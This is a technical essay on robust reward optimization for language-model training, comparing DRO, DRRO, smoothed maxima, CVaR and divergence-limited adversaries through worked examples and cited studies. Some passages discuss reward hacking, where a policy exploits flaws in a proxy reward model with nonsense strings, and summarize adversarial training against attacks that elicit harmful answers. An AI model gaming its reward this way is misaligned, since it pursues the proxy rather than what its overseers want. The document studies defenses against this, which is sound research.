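Which policy is better depends on how the proxy is wrong. If E's true reward is 1 instead of 3, DRO's policy averages 1.50 and DRRO's averages 1.25. If E's true reward is 5, DRO's policy averages 3.50 and DRRO's averages 4.25.

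The case for regret is strongest when some situations are bad whatever one does. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two possible predictions, 0.3 and 0.6, scored by squared error. In the quiet situation, the quantity is always 0.1. In the noisy situation, it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so even the best prediction has an average error of 0.25. Minimizing the worst error selects 0.6, because its average error in the noisy situation is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Minimizing the worst regret selects 0.3, because it is only slightly worse in the noisy situation and much better in the quiet one, where its error is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for 0.6.

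They also show that minimizing the worst regret can lead to an arguably worse choice. One option has errors of 0.50 and 0.90 in two situations, and another has errors of 0.51 and 0.40. A third has no error in the first situation and an error of 1 in the second. Including the third option raises the other two options' regret in the first situation, so their worst regrets are 0.50 and 0.51. The first option is therefore chosen despite its 0.90 error, because its worst regret is 0.01 lower.

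Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO's best policy achieves at least as much true reward as DRO's whenever the proxy ranks every response correctly. This supports DRRO less than it seems to, because when the ranking is correct, always giving the top-rated response does at least as well as either policy. The theorem therefore shows that DRRO hedges less than DRO when no hedging is needed.

They also derive upper bounds on each method's regret when training keeps the policy close to its starting point. DRO's bound grows with the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best nearby policy and its probability in the reward model's training data. DRRO's bound replaces the first probability with the difference between two policies' probabilities, which is small where the policies agree. But DRRO's bound can be larger than DRO's if the two policies put their probability on different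 responses. Both bounds again depend on a maximum over all responses.

DRO's own penalty also depends on a hidden maximum, the probability of the single most likely response. In the five-response example this response is A, and a group of four contains A 94% of the time. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that with longer texts, a random draw is almost never the most probable one. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, the text made of those tokens has a probability of about 1 in 2,900 after 10 tokens and $2 \times 10^{-35}$ after 100.

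The most probable response can also be very short. For one story opening, *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports that the most probable continuation was no text at all, with a probability of about 1 in 2,400. For another opening, it was "Kaylee picked a beagle puppy", at about 1 in 700, and a group of 16 responses would contain that sentence about 2% of the time. A trainer can at least search for probable texts, for instance by choosing the most likely token at each step. The probability of any text found this way is a lower bound on the maximum.

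Some cautious methods avoid the hidden maximum because they don't let the adversary move one budget between responses. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution of plausible rewards for each response and replace its reward by

$$-\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the plausible rewards and a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. If a response is equally likely to deserve 1 or 3 and $\beta = 1$, the result is 1.57, which is below the mean of 2. The trainer can calculate this for each sampled response without knowing anything about the others, but needs a reward model that provides such a distribution, and standard ones output a single number.

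### A bonus for one response

To train a model with DRRO, the trainer needs the gradient of the objective. Without the constant $\delta$, minimizing the worst-case regret means maximizing

$$F(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i r_i - \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\pi_i).$$

Let $i^\star$ be the response with the largest uncovered reward, and suppose no other response ties with it. Raising its probability by a small amount $h$ adds $r_{i^\star} h$ to the average and lowers the maximum by $\delta h$. Raising any other response's probability affects only the average. The derivative with respect to $\pi_i$ is therefore $r_i + \delta$ for $i^\star$ and $r_i$ for every other response. A model's probabilities depend on its parameters $\theta$, and since $\nabla_\theta \pi_i = \pi_i \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_i$,

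$$\nabla_\theta F = \sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_i, \qquad b_i = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } i = i^\star \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the usual gradient for training on a reward, with a bonus of $\delta$ for one response. The factor $\pi_i$ makes it an average over the policy's own responses, so a trainer who knew $i^\star$ could estimate it from an ordinary group. They would add $\delta$ to the reward whenever a sampled response was $i^\star$ and change nothing else. In the example, E would count as 4 instead of 3. (DRO works the other way round and subtracts $\delta$ from the most probable response.)

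DRRO raises a reward to guard against the possibility that a response the policy neglects was even better than the proxy indicated. Giving that response more often reduces the possible regret. As its probability rises, its uncovered reward falls, until another response has the largest uncovered reward and gets the bonus. At the best policy, responses often tie for the largest uncovered reward. With $\delta = 2$, E and D tie at 1.5, so the gradient formula no longer applies, and the bonus would tend to alternate between them if training took small steps.

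Even if a trainer could find $i^\star$ exactly, the result might be undesirable. Any one text of ordinary length is so improbable that, unless the budget is enormous, $\delta\pi_i$ is negligible and the largest uncovered reward is practically the highest proxy reward of any string. That string could be nonsense that exploits a flaw in the reward model, in which case the exact rule would give its bonus only to that string.

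### When the group chooses the winner

Wang and colleagues also tested a winner-takes-all version of DRRO, which gives the bonus to the response with the largest uncovered reward in the group. Their main version replaces the maximum with a smoother quantity. Suppose the trainer draws groups of four in the five-response example, still with $\delta = 1$, and uses the table's probabilities unchanged.

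E wins whenever it appears, which happens in $1 - 0.99^4$ = 3.9% of groups. D wins if it appears and E does not, with probability $0.99^4 - 0.95^4$ = 14.6%. The other probabilities follow the same way.

| Response | Uncovered reward | Chance of winning the group | Average bonus per appearance | Exact bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2.99 | 3.9% | 0.99 | 1 |
| D | 1.96 | 14.6% | 0.91 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 63.6% | 0.53 | 0 |
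| C | 0.65 | 11.6% | 0.19 | 0 |
| A | 0.50 | 6.3% | 0.03 | 0 |

The sampled maximum averages about 1.08, while the true maximum is 2.99. A trainer who used the sampled maximum would estimate the worst-case regret at about 0.99, when it is 2.90.

E gets almost exactly the right bonus, falling slightly short only because E occasionally appears twice in a group and just one copy can receive it. The problem is that in the 96% of groups without E, the bonus goes to a response the adversary would never have chosen.

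GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a response gains from the bonus only if its bonus is above the average, which is 0.25 here. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, the push towards each response is roughly its surplus times its probability. This is 0.084 for B and 0.007 for E. Under the exact rule, it would be -0.003 for B and 0.010 for E. The group's rule therefore mainly trains the model to give B, whose uncovered reward is less than a third of E's.

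### Paying the bonus too often

The sampled rule also gives bonuses far more often than the exact rule. E makes up 1% of the policy's responses, so the exact rule gives a bonus to 1% of samples, and the average bonus per sample is $\delta\pi_{i^\star} = 0.01$. The sampled rule gives a bonus to one response in every group, however rare the true maximizer is, so with groups of four the average is $\delta/G = 0.25$.

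Wang and colleagues use a smaller budget in their implementation, $\tilde\delta = (G/n)\,\delta$. They reason that $\delta$ is a total over $n$ responses and should shrink in proportion when the trainer uses only $G$ of them. They also divide each sampled response's probability by the sum of the probabilities in its group, because the raw values can be extremely small. If every response has a probability of about $1/n$, this division makes the probabilities about $n/G$ times larger, so the product $\delta\pi_i$ stays the same despite the smaller budget.

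With the new budget, the average bonus per sample is $\tilde\delta/G = \delta/n$. This matches the exact rule's $\delta\pi_{i^\star}$ only if the maximizing response has probability $1/n$, as it would under a uniform policy. In the example, $\tilde\delta$ is 0.8 and the average bonus is 0.2, which is still 20 times the exact rule's value. If all five responses had probability 0.2, both rules would give an average bonus of 0.2.

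A trainer could instead lower the budget to $\tilde\delta = 0.04$, which would make the average correct. But E would then receive only about 4% of its correct bonus, because the other responses would still win 96% of the groups. A different budget would change this only if it also changed the order of the uncovered rewards.

Language models are far from uniform. For 128-token responses, $1/n$ is about $e^{-1527}$, while a typical sampled response might have a probability of $e^{-64}$. The assumption behind the rescaling is therefore wrong by a factor of $e^{1463}$, or about $10^{635}$. If $\delta$ grew in proportion to $n$, every typical response would have a very large negative uncovered reward, and the maximum would belong to a string that the policy would almost never produce.

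In practice the trainer sets $\tilde\delta$ directly, so $n$ is never used. Wang and colleagues' standard fixed budget is $2.5G$, or 40 for a group of 16. If 16 responses have equal proxy rewards and the winner gets 40 extra, GRPO's normalization gives the winner an advantage of 3.87 and each other response −0.26. A one-point difference in proxy reward then changes an advantage by only about 0.1, so the choice of winner almost entirely determines the update.

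Dividing by the group's total probability also affects which response gets the bonus. Suppose the most probable response in a group is at least five nats more likely than the next, which can easily happen with long texts. It then has at least 90% of the group's total probability, so its uncovered reward falls by at least 36 points, while no other response's falls by more than 0.3. Unless the proxy rewards differ by tens of points, the bonus goes to one of the best-rated responses among the other 15, usually the best. The result then depends very little on the exact probabilities in the formula.

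For an initial value of the budget, Wang and colleagues compare the proxy and gold rewards on a pilot sample from the starting policy. This measures typical errors and can miss rare large ones. In some runs they also let the budget grow with the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy $\pi_0$. They justify this with a bound on the proxy's average error under the current policy. If $h$ is the size of the error on a response, then for any $\lambda > 0$,

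$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big].$$

They treat the last term as a constant, which is reasonable because it depends only on the starting policy. But the term's exponential gives rare large errors enormous weight, so an estimate from a small pilot sample could be much too low.

### Why the bonus needs only one response's probability

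Limiting the sum of the absolute errors, known as the $\ell_1$ norm, is not the only way to restrict the adversary. The trainer could limit the largest single error (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) or the square root of the sum of squared errors (the $\ell_2$ norm). For any norm in this family, Wang and colleagues show that the worst-case regret is

$$\max_i\Big[r_i - \sum_j \pi_j r_j + \delta\,c_i\Big],$$

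where $c_i$ is the most that one unit of budget can add to the regret against response $i$.

With $\ell_1$, the adversary puts the whole unit on response $i$, so $c_i = 1 - \pi_i$. With $\ell_\infty$, it can raise response $i$ by 1 and lower every other response by 1. Lowering the others adds their total probability, which is also $1-\pi_i$, so $c_i = 2(1-\pi_i)$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\delta$ therefore gives the same best policy as an $\ell_1$ budget of $2\delta$. In both cases the trainer needs only $\pi_i$, which the model provides when it generates the response.

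With $\ell_2$, the amount also depends on how the policy divides the remaining probability:

$$c_i = \sqrt{1 - 2\pi_i + \sum_j \pi_j^2}.$$

Suppose response $i$ has a probability of 0.5. If one other response has the remaining 0.5, $c_i$ is 0.71, but if 100 others share it equally, $c_i$ is 0.50. The trainer therefore can't calculate $c_i$ from $\pi_i$ alone. Wang and colleagues prove that, with three or more responses, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are the only norms in the family for which $\pi_i$ is enough.

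A trainer could try to get around the difficulty with $\ell_2$ by estimating the sum $\sum_j \pi_j^2$ from samples, since it is the average probability of a response drawn from the policy. With $\ell_1$ there is nothing to estimate, and the adversary's error falls on a single response. A trainer can then compute the uncovered reward of any response in the group from that response's score and probability.

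## Replacing the maximum with a smoother quantity

DRRO's main version avoids giving the whole bonus to one response. It replaces the maximum with the log-sum-exp, a smooth function in which every response counts and high-scoring ones count most. Write $a_i = r_i - \delta\pi_i$ for the uncovered reward of response $i$. For a temperature $\tau > 0$, the smoothed maximum is

$$S_\tau = \tau \ln \sum_{i=1}^n e^{a_i/\tau}.$$

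Let $M$ be the largest $a_i$. The sum contains the term $e^{M/\tau}$, and each of its $n$ terms is positive and no larger than that one, so the sum lies between $e^{M/\tau}$ and $n e^{M/\tau}$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\tau$ gives

$$M \le S_\tau \le M + \tau \ln n.$$

In the five-response example with $\delta = 1$, the true maximum is 2.99. At $\tau = 1$ the smoothed value is 3.50, and its upper bound is 4.60. At $\tau = 0.2$ the smoothed value is 2.991.

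Increasing $a_i$ slightly raises $S_\tau$ in proportion to

$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\tau}}.$$

These shares sum to one, and Wang and colleagues call them the soft adversarial distribution. Because $a_i$ falls by $\delta$ for each unit of $\pi_i$, the bonus for response $i$ becomes $\delta\sigma_i$. At $\tau = 1$, E gets 60% of the bonus, D gets 22%, and the other three get 5% to 7% each. At $\tau = 0.2$, E gets 99.4%. The shares also change gradually, so two tied responses split the bonus equally, whereas the exact rule would switch it back and forth between them.

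The smoothed maximum also has an adversary of its own. It equals the largest value of

$$\sum_i q_i a_i + \tau H(q)$$

over all distributions $q$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy, which is zero when $q$ has a single response and $\ln n$ when it spreads evenly over all of them. This adversary gains by choosing high scores and by spreading out. At $\tau = 1$ in the example, its average score is 2.35 and its entropy adds 1.14. With five responses the second part is modest, but it grows with the number of responses.

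### When poor responses outnumber good ones

For 128-token responses, $\ln n$ is about 1,527. With Wang and colleagues' temperature of 2, the smoothed value can therefore exceed the maximum by up to about 3,050 reward units under the bound. By comparison, no method in their main results had raised the average proxy reward by as much as 3 when its gold reward peaked. The 3,050 figure is calculated from their settings rather than measured, and their training code never computes the full sum.

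The excess would actually be about this large if the uncovered rewards of all strings lay within 20 units of the best. Every term in the sum would then be at least $e^{(M-20)/\tau}$, so $S_\tau$ would be at least $M - 20 + \tau \ln n$, which is about 3,030 above the maximum.

A constant excess would not affect training, which uses only the gradient, but the gradient has the same problem. With scores in a 20-unit range and $\tau = 2$, the best string's share is at most $e^{10}/n$, about 22,000 times an equal share. It would therefore get less than $10^{-658}$ of the bonus, and gibberish would get nearly all the rest.

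Even together, fluent responses could not outweigh the gibberish. If there were $e^{64}$ of them and each scored 20 units higher, their combined weight would be $e^{74}$, against roughly $e^{1527}$ for the gibberish. One response that scores 10 units above all others would need a temperature of about $10/1527$, or 0.0065, to get half the bonus. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 2, 5 and 10.

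At any of these temperatures, the exact smoothed objective mostly measures how many strings exist. The algorithm's behavior in practice depends on how it weights the few responses it has sampled.

### Weighting responses by their probability

A trainer can stop gibberish from dominating by weighting each term by the policy's probability:

$$S^{\pi}_\tau = \tau \ln \sum_i \pi_i e^{a_i/\tau} = \tau \ln \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{a/\tau}\big].$$

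*CurveRL* (2026) calls this formula the entropic risk family when it is applied to rewards, and notes that its value is never below the plain average. It also reports that researchers who study risk-sensitive training have not agreed on a best measure of risk.

The weighted value can't exceed the maximum, because it takes the logarithm of an average. Dropping every term except that of the best response $y^\star$ gives a lower limit:

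$$M - \tau \ln\frac{1}{\pi(y^\star)} \le S^{\pi}_\tau \le M.$$

The probability of the best response now matters instead of the number of strings. In the example, the weighted value is 0.85 at $\tau = 1$, barely above the average uncovered reward of 0.73, and about 2.07 at $\tau = 0.2$. If the best response has probability $e^{-64}$, the weighted value at $\tau = 2$ could be as much as 128 reward units below the maximum. If near-maximal responses together have a probability of 1%, the gap at the same $\tau$ is at most about 9.2 units plus the small amount by which their rewards fall short of the maximum.

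The adversary in this version loses $\tau$ for each nat of KL divergence from the policy. Always choosing E would give a divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, so at $\tau = 1$ the adversary would end up with $2.99 - 4.61 = -1.62$. It does better by staying close to the policy and slightly favoring responses with higher scores.

| Response | Unweighted, τ = 1 | Unweighted, τ = 0.2 | Policy-weighted, τ = 1 | Policy-weighted, τ = 0.2 |
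|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60% | 99.4% | 9% | 97.6% |
| D | 22% | 0.6% | 12% | 2.3% |
| B | 7% | under 0.1% | 32% | 0.1% |
| C | 6% | under 0.1% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| A | 5% | under 0.1% | 35% | under 0.1% |

The table shows each response's share of the bonus. At $\tau = 1$, policy weighting gives the largest share to A, which has the lowest uncovered reward of the five.

These shares are correct only if the trainer freezes the weights $\pi_i$ during the update. Otherwise, because a response with zero weight drops out of the sum, the policy can reduce the smoothed maximum by no longer producing E. At $\tau = 1$ the derivative of the full objective with respect to E's probability would be −5.4 instead of about 3.1, so training would lower the probability of the response that DRRO is meant to protect.

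A related calculation shows how low the temperature has to be before only the best responses gain. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) trains on exponentially weighted rewards with $\beta = 1/\tau$, in order to favour rare good answers. If the best responses have total probability $\pi^\star$ and lead the next best by $\Delta$, every other response gets a negative advantage once

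$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\ln\frac{1}{\pi^\star}.$$

For the proxy rewards in the example, this means a temperature of about 0.22 or less. At $\tau = 1$, B and D would gain along with E. If the lead were 1 and the best response had probability $e^{-64}$, the temperature would have to be at most 1/64. The paper also proves that, even when the trainer can compute every average exactly, lowering the temperature (increasing $\beta$) beyond some point makes each update raise the best responses' probability by less.

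### Why smoothing finds no unseen responses

To estimate the policy-weighted value from a group of $G$ responses, the trainer replaces the average over the policy with the group's average:

$$\hat S = \tau \ln\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} e^{a^{(k)}/\tau}\Big).$$

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the quantity in brackets is at most $e^{\max_k a^{(k)}/\tau}$. Therefore $\hat S$ is at most the sampled maximum for every group and every temperature. If the 16 carpet answers each score at most 3, the smoothed estimate is at most 3, whatever the unseen answer scores.

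The estimate is also too low on average for the smoothed target itself, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Lowering the temperature brings the target closer to the maximum but makes it harder to estimate. In the example with groups of four, the average estimate at $\tau = 1$ is between 0.73 and 0.85, close to its target of 0.85, but that target is far below the maximum of 2.99. At $\tau = 0.2$, the target rises to 2.07, but the average estimate stays below 1.08, the average sampled maximum.

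Estimating the unweighted sum requires dividing each sampled term by its probability. This can push the estimate above the highest sampled score, but the excess comes from the weights and gives no information about unseen scores.

### Averaging over the worst few percent

A trainer who can accept a target other than the maximum might use CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses. For uncovered rewards, the highest values are the worst. In the example, the worst 5% consists of E and D, with an average of $0.2 \times 2.99 + 0.8 \times 1.96 = 2.17$.

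One extremely rare response barely affects this average, but 5% of 16 responses is only 0.8 of a response. When a trainer estimates CVaR from $G$ samples, each sample can receive a weight of at most $1/(\alpha G)$, which is 1.25 here. Because this limit is above 1, the highest-scoring sample can take all the weight, and the CVaR estimate equals the sampled maximum.

More samples still improve the estimate of one target faster than the other. The average estimates below are for the three invented scorers used earlier to show how the sampled maximum grows.

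| Scorer | True average of the worst 5% | Estimate from 16 | Estimate from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 0 to 1 | 0.975 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| Normal | 2.06 | 1.77 | 2.02 |
| Heavy tail | 8.9 | 7.1 | 8.7 |

With 100 samples, the average estimate is within about 2% of the target in all three rows. Individual estimates would still vary a lot under the heavy tail.

Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the usual method of training on CVaR updates the policy using only the worst $\alpha$ share of sampled runs. A trainer with $\alpha = 5\%$ therefore discards 95% of the runs, and the policy learns nothing from its successes. The method weights each remaining run by the difference between its return and the sample's $\alpha$-quantile, so the gradient is zero if the worst runs all have the same return.

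The problem is more basic with a group of 16. If the trainer defines the quantile as the lowest return with at least 5% of the sample at or below it, the quantile is the group's minimum return. The only run that counts then differs from the quantile by zero, so the group produces no gradient.

To remedy this, Luo and Delage add a second term, the average quantile over the tail, which they can train step by step on all the data. In tasks where they could check whether a policy avoided risk, their method did substantially better than the usual CVaR method.

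When the goal is only to measure a fixed policy's CVaR, the inefficiency comes from runs that never reach the dangerous steps. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for processes whose steps an evaluator can restart individually. The method uses a pilot sample to estimate how strongly the randomness in each step affects the tail average, then samples the most influential steps more heavily. On a small navigation task, it reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs of the same total length. In a test where a language model reviewed answers to financial questions in six calls, a more cautious variant had an error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than complete runs.

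The method assumes a fixed, finite set of steps, so it suits a repeated review prompt better than the partial texts of a free response. The pilot can also miss a rare outcome. This happened in Bourigault and colleagues' first language-model experiments, so they added the cautious variant, which sends half of the budget to frequently visited steps.

They also show that CVaR adds nothing to the mean when each response scores either 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and failures are rarer than $\alpha$. The worst $\alpha$ share then contains every failure, so its average is $1 - p/\alpha$, where $p$ is the failure rate. This depends on the responses only through $p$, so CVaR just rescales the pass rate. With 1% failures and $\alpha = 5\%$, for example, CVaR is 0.8.

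### Keeping the tail threshold between groups

A group of 16 gives a poor CVaR estimate partly because it has to determine both where the tail begins and how bad the tail is. Another way to write CVaR separates the two. For the average of the highest $\alpha$ share,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a) = \min_\eta \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

and the best threshold $\eta$ is the score where the tail begins. Once the trainer fixes $\eta$, only an ordinary average remains, and even a small group estimates that without bias.

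In the example, any $\eta$ between 0.90 and 1.96 gives the correct answer of 2.17. With $\eta = 1$ and groups of four, the estimate is 1 in the 81% of groups that contain neither D nor E. It rises to 5.8 if D appears once and to about 11 if E appears once. These estimates average 2.17, so their errors cancel across many groups. But a threshold of $\eta = 0.5$, which is below the range that works, gives 5.0.

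*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to train a policy whose users can choose $\alpha$ when they run it. A small network predicts the threshold from the prompt and $\alpha$, so what it learns from one group carries over to later ones. An earlier method instead ranked each batch of samples and trained on the worst. The error in the new method's estimated gradients shrinks with more prompts and more responses per prompt. In experiments with models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the single policy performed about as well as policies trained separately for each $\alpha$.

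This removes the bias that comes from choosing a new threshold for every group, but it does not make tail responses appear more often.

### Limiting how far the adversary can reweight

Another way to soften the target is to limit the adversary so that it can't simply pick any response. The trainer lets it change the probabilities of responses, as long as the new distribution stays within some divergence of the original.

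Putting all the weight on a case of probability $p$ gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats. That is 2.8 nats for one of 16 equally weighted samples and 64 nats for a response with probability $e^{-64}$. An adversary limited to 1 nat can't put all its weight on either, so it spreads its weight over several bad cases.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, use such an adversary to train models to resist harmful requests. Their method, WARDEN, starts with an existing attack that searches for small changes to the model's numerical representation of a prompt that make a harmful answer more likely. Each attacked example has a loss $\ell$, and WARDEN replaces the average loss with

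$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the KL budget and $\kappa$ is a small constant for stability. This is the weighted log-sum-exp again, with $\lambda + \kappa$ as its temperature. WARDEN either learns $\lambda$ along with the model or solves for it at every step. Fixing $\lambda$ in advance worked substantially worse.

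Four kinds of attack on Mistral-7B succeeded 44.1% of the time on average after one standard form of adversarial training, and 20.6% of the time when WARDEN reweighted the losses. On Zephyr-7B, the average fell from 22.6% to 12.1%. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the smaller gains in other comparisons are less certain. One version of WARDEN reduced the success rate on Llama-3-8B to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless queries properly.

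WARDEN can only increase the weight of examples it already has, so much of its protection depends on the attack, which produces bad cases that random sampling would rarely find.

A chi-squared limit leads to a penalty based on variance. Let $w$ be the factor by which the adversary multiplies each response's probability, and suppose the root mean square of $w - 1$ is at most $c$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

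$$\mathbb{E}[wa] - \mathbb{E}[a] = \mathbb{E}\big[(w-1)(a-\mathbb{E}[a])\big] \le c \cdot \mathrm{sd}(a).$$

The worst case is therefore the mean plus $c$ standard deviations, as long as no weight would have to be negative. In the example the standard deviation is 0.38, so an adversary with $c = 1$ reaches 1.11. To put all its weight on E and reach 2.99, it would need $c = \sqrt{99}$, or about 9.9.

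### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

The same inequality leads to a method for training against a set of plausible true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume the true reward has a known correlation $\rho$ with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. An adversary may choose any reward with that correlation, and the trainer maximizes the average reward under the worst choice.

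Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a part unrelated to the proxy, which the adversary controls. Let $m$ be the new policy's average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ the mean square of $w - 1$, where $w$ is now the new policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. The proxy accounts for $m^2$ of $\chi^2$, and the adversary can exploit the rest, so the worst average reward is

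$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}.$$

If the true reward has this correlation, the formula is a lower limit on the improvement over the reference policy. If the reference is the five-response policy and the new policy always answers E, then $m$ is 6.37 and $\chi^2$ is 99. With $\rho = 0.9$ the guaranteed improvement is 2.4 standard deviations, but with $\rho = 0.4$ the true reward could fall by as much as 4.5 standard deviations. The formula guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is above about 0.77.

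The formula contains no maximum over responses because the correlation and variance constraints prevent the adversary from giving an extreme reward to anything the reference policy does often. The adversary can still assign any reward to things the reference policy never does, so the worst case has no lower limit there.

The penalty would be too large to be useful if it were applied to whole responses at the KL divergences that training reaches. Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs peaked at about 39 nats, and $\chi^2 + 1$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so with $\rho = 0.4$ the penalty would be hundreds of millions of standard deviations. Liu, Sun and Zheng instead compare how often the policies take particular actions in particular states, and train a second network to estimate the ratio of those frequencies.

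The method was tested on traffic control, a pandemic simulation, glucose monitoring, a small tomato-watering game and language model training. In the traffic, pandemic, glucose and language model tests, it had a better worst-case reward than ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference policy, and stayed competitive on the true reward. Part of ORPO's weakness came from a poorly trained ratio network, since training that network for longer improved ORPO too.

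The formula gives no protection against actions that the reference policy never took. The reported worst cases leave out any run containing such actions, and the researchers report separately how often these actions occur. They found none in the pandemic and glucose tests, but warn that the ratio network may have failed to detect rare ones.

### How biased the group estimates are

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, worked out how far small-batch estimates of such objectives fall short. They proved that the average estimate never exceeds the true value, for CVaR and for adversaries with a divergence limit or penalty. For CVaR, this is because the formula takes a minimum over the threshold. Each batch's estimate uses the threshold that minimizes it, so the average of these estimates is at most the value with one threshold for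 all batches.

For losses between 0 and $B$, the shortfall in CVaR is at most a constant times

$$B\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}\Big\},$$

where $n$ is the batch size. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and 16 samples, $\alpha n$ is below 1 and the bound says nothing useful. At 2,000 samples it falls to a tenth of the range, times the constant. For a chi-squared penalty the shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, nobody can improve these bounds without further assumptions, because losses that are zero except for occasional failures come close to them.

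Smoothing introduces much less error for CVaR than for a maximum over all strings. Levy and colleagues show that adding a KL term with temperature $\tau$ lowers CVaR by at most $\tau\ln(1/\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\tau = 2$, this limit is about 6 reward units, compared with 3,050 for the log-sum-exp bound.

They also study an estimator that gives the same average gradient as a large batch while usually drawing far fewer samples. It starts from a small batch, picks a larger batch size at random, and measures the difference between the gradient of the whole larger batch and the average gradient of its two halves. It divides this difference by the probability of picking that size, so that rarely chosen sizes count fully on average. Matching the average gradient of a 1,024-sample batch from a starting size of 16 takes 112 samples on average. The estimate still has the bias of a 1,024-sample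 batch, and the random sizes make it noisier. In their image-classification experiments it did worse than ordinary batches, whose bias was negligible even at a batch size of 10.

That last finding came from simple linear classifiers and may not carry over to language models. But one of their theorems gives a condition under which small batches are enough, even for the maximum. If moving up by one percentile never raises the loss by more than $g$, the shortfall is at most a constant times $100g/n$. The even spread from 0 to 1 meets this condition with $g = 0.01$, but the carpet answers meet it only with a $g$ too large to be useful, because the score jumps from about 3 to 40 within a tiny fraction of a percentile.

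## Importance weights computed from the training group

Under DRRO's smoothed objective, response $i$ should get a bonus of $\delta\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is its share of the soft adversarial distribution. To calculate that share exactly, a trainer would have to sum $e^{a/\tau}$ over every possible response, where $a$ is the response's uncovered reward. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the share from the training group, using self-normalized importance sampling.

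### How self-normalized importance sampling works

The method estimates averages under one distribution, the target, from samples of another, the proposal. It doesn't need the target's probabilities, only numbers proportional to them. For DRRO those numbers are the values of $e^{a/\tau}$, and the steps are as follows:

1. Draw $K$ responses from the proposal $q$.
2. Divide each response's $e^{a/\tau}$ by its probability under $q$. Call the result $u$.
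3. Divide each $u$ by the total of all the $u$'s in the sample. The resulting weights $w$ sum to one.
4. To estimate the target's average of some quantity, multiply each response's value by its $w$ and add up the products.

Step 2 is ordinary importance weighting. Step 3 removes the need to know the sum over all responses, because that sum would divide every weight equally and so cancels. This introduces a bias, because the total in step 3 is an estimate, but the bias shrinks as $K$ grows.

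Any language model could serve as the proposal if it can produce the responses that matter to the target. Wang and colleagues use the current policy, which is already in memory and has already produced the group, so $K$ is the group size $G$. The bonus for a sampled response $y$ is then

$$\delta\, G\, w(y)\, \pi(y).$$

The group's average $u$, written $\hat Z$, estimates the sum of $e^{a/\tau}$ over all responses, so the estimated share of $y$ is $e^{a(y)/\tau}/\hat Z$. Substituting $u = e^{a/\tau}/\pi$ gives $G\,w(y)\,\pi(y)$ for this share.

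Within one group, the bonuses are therefore always proportional to $e^{a/\tau}$. The importance weights only affect $\hat Z$, which scales all the group's bonuses by the same factor.

### Why rare responses get too little

In the five-response example with $\delta = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the exact sum is 33.0. Suppose a group of four contains A twice, B once and C once. Their values of $u$ are 3.3, 3.3, 8.2 and 12.8, so the estimate of the sum is their average, 6.9. Every bonus in the group is 4.8 times too large because the estimate leaves out D and E, which together have 82% of the probability in the soft adversarial distribution.

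If E replaces C, the average $u$ rises to 501, because E's $u$ is 19.9/0.01, or 1,989. Every bonus is then about 15 times too small, so E gets 0.04 instead of 0.60.

| Response | Exact bonus | Average bonus per appearance in groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.28 |

E still gets the largest bonus in any group it appears in, but that bonus is small. Large bonuses go to responses in groups made up entirely of ordinary responses.

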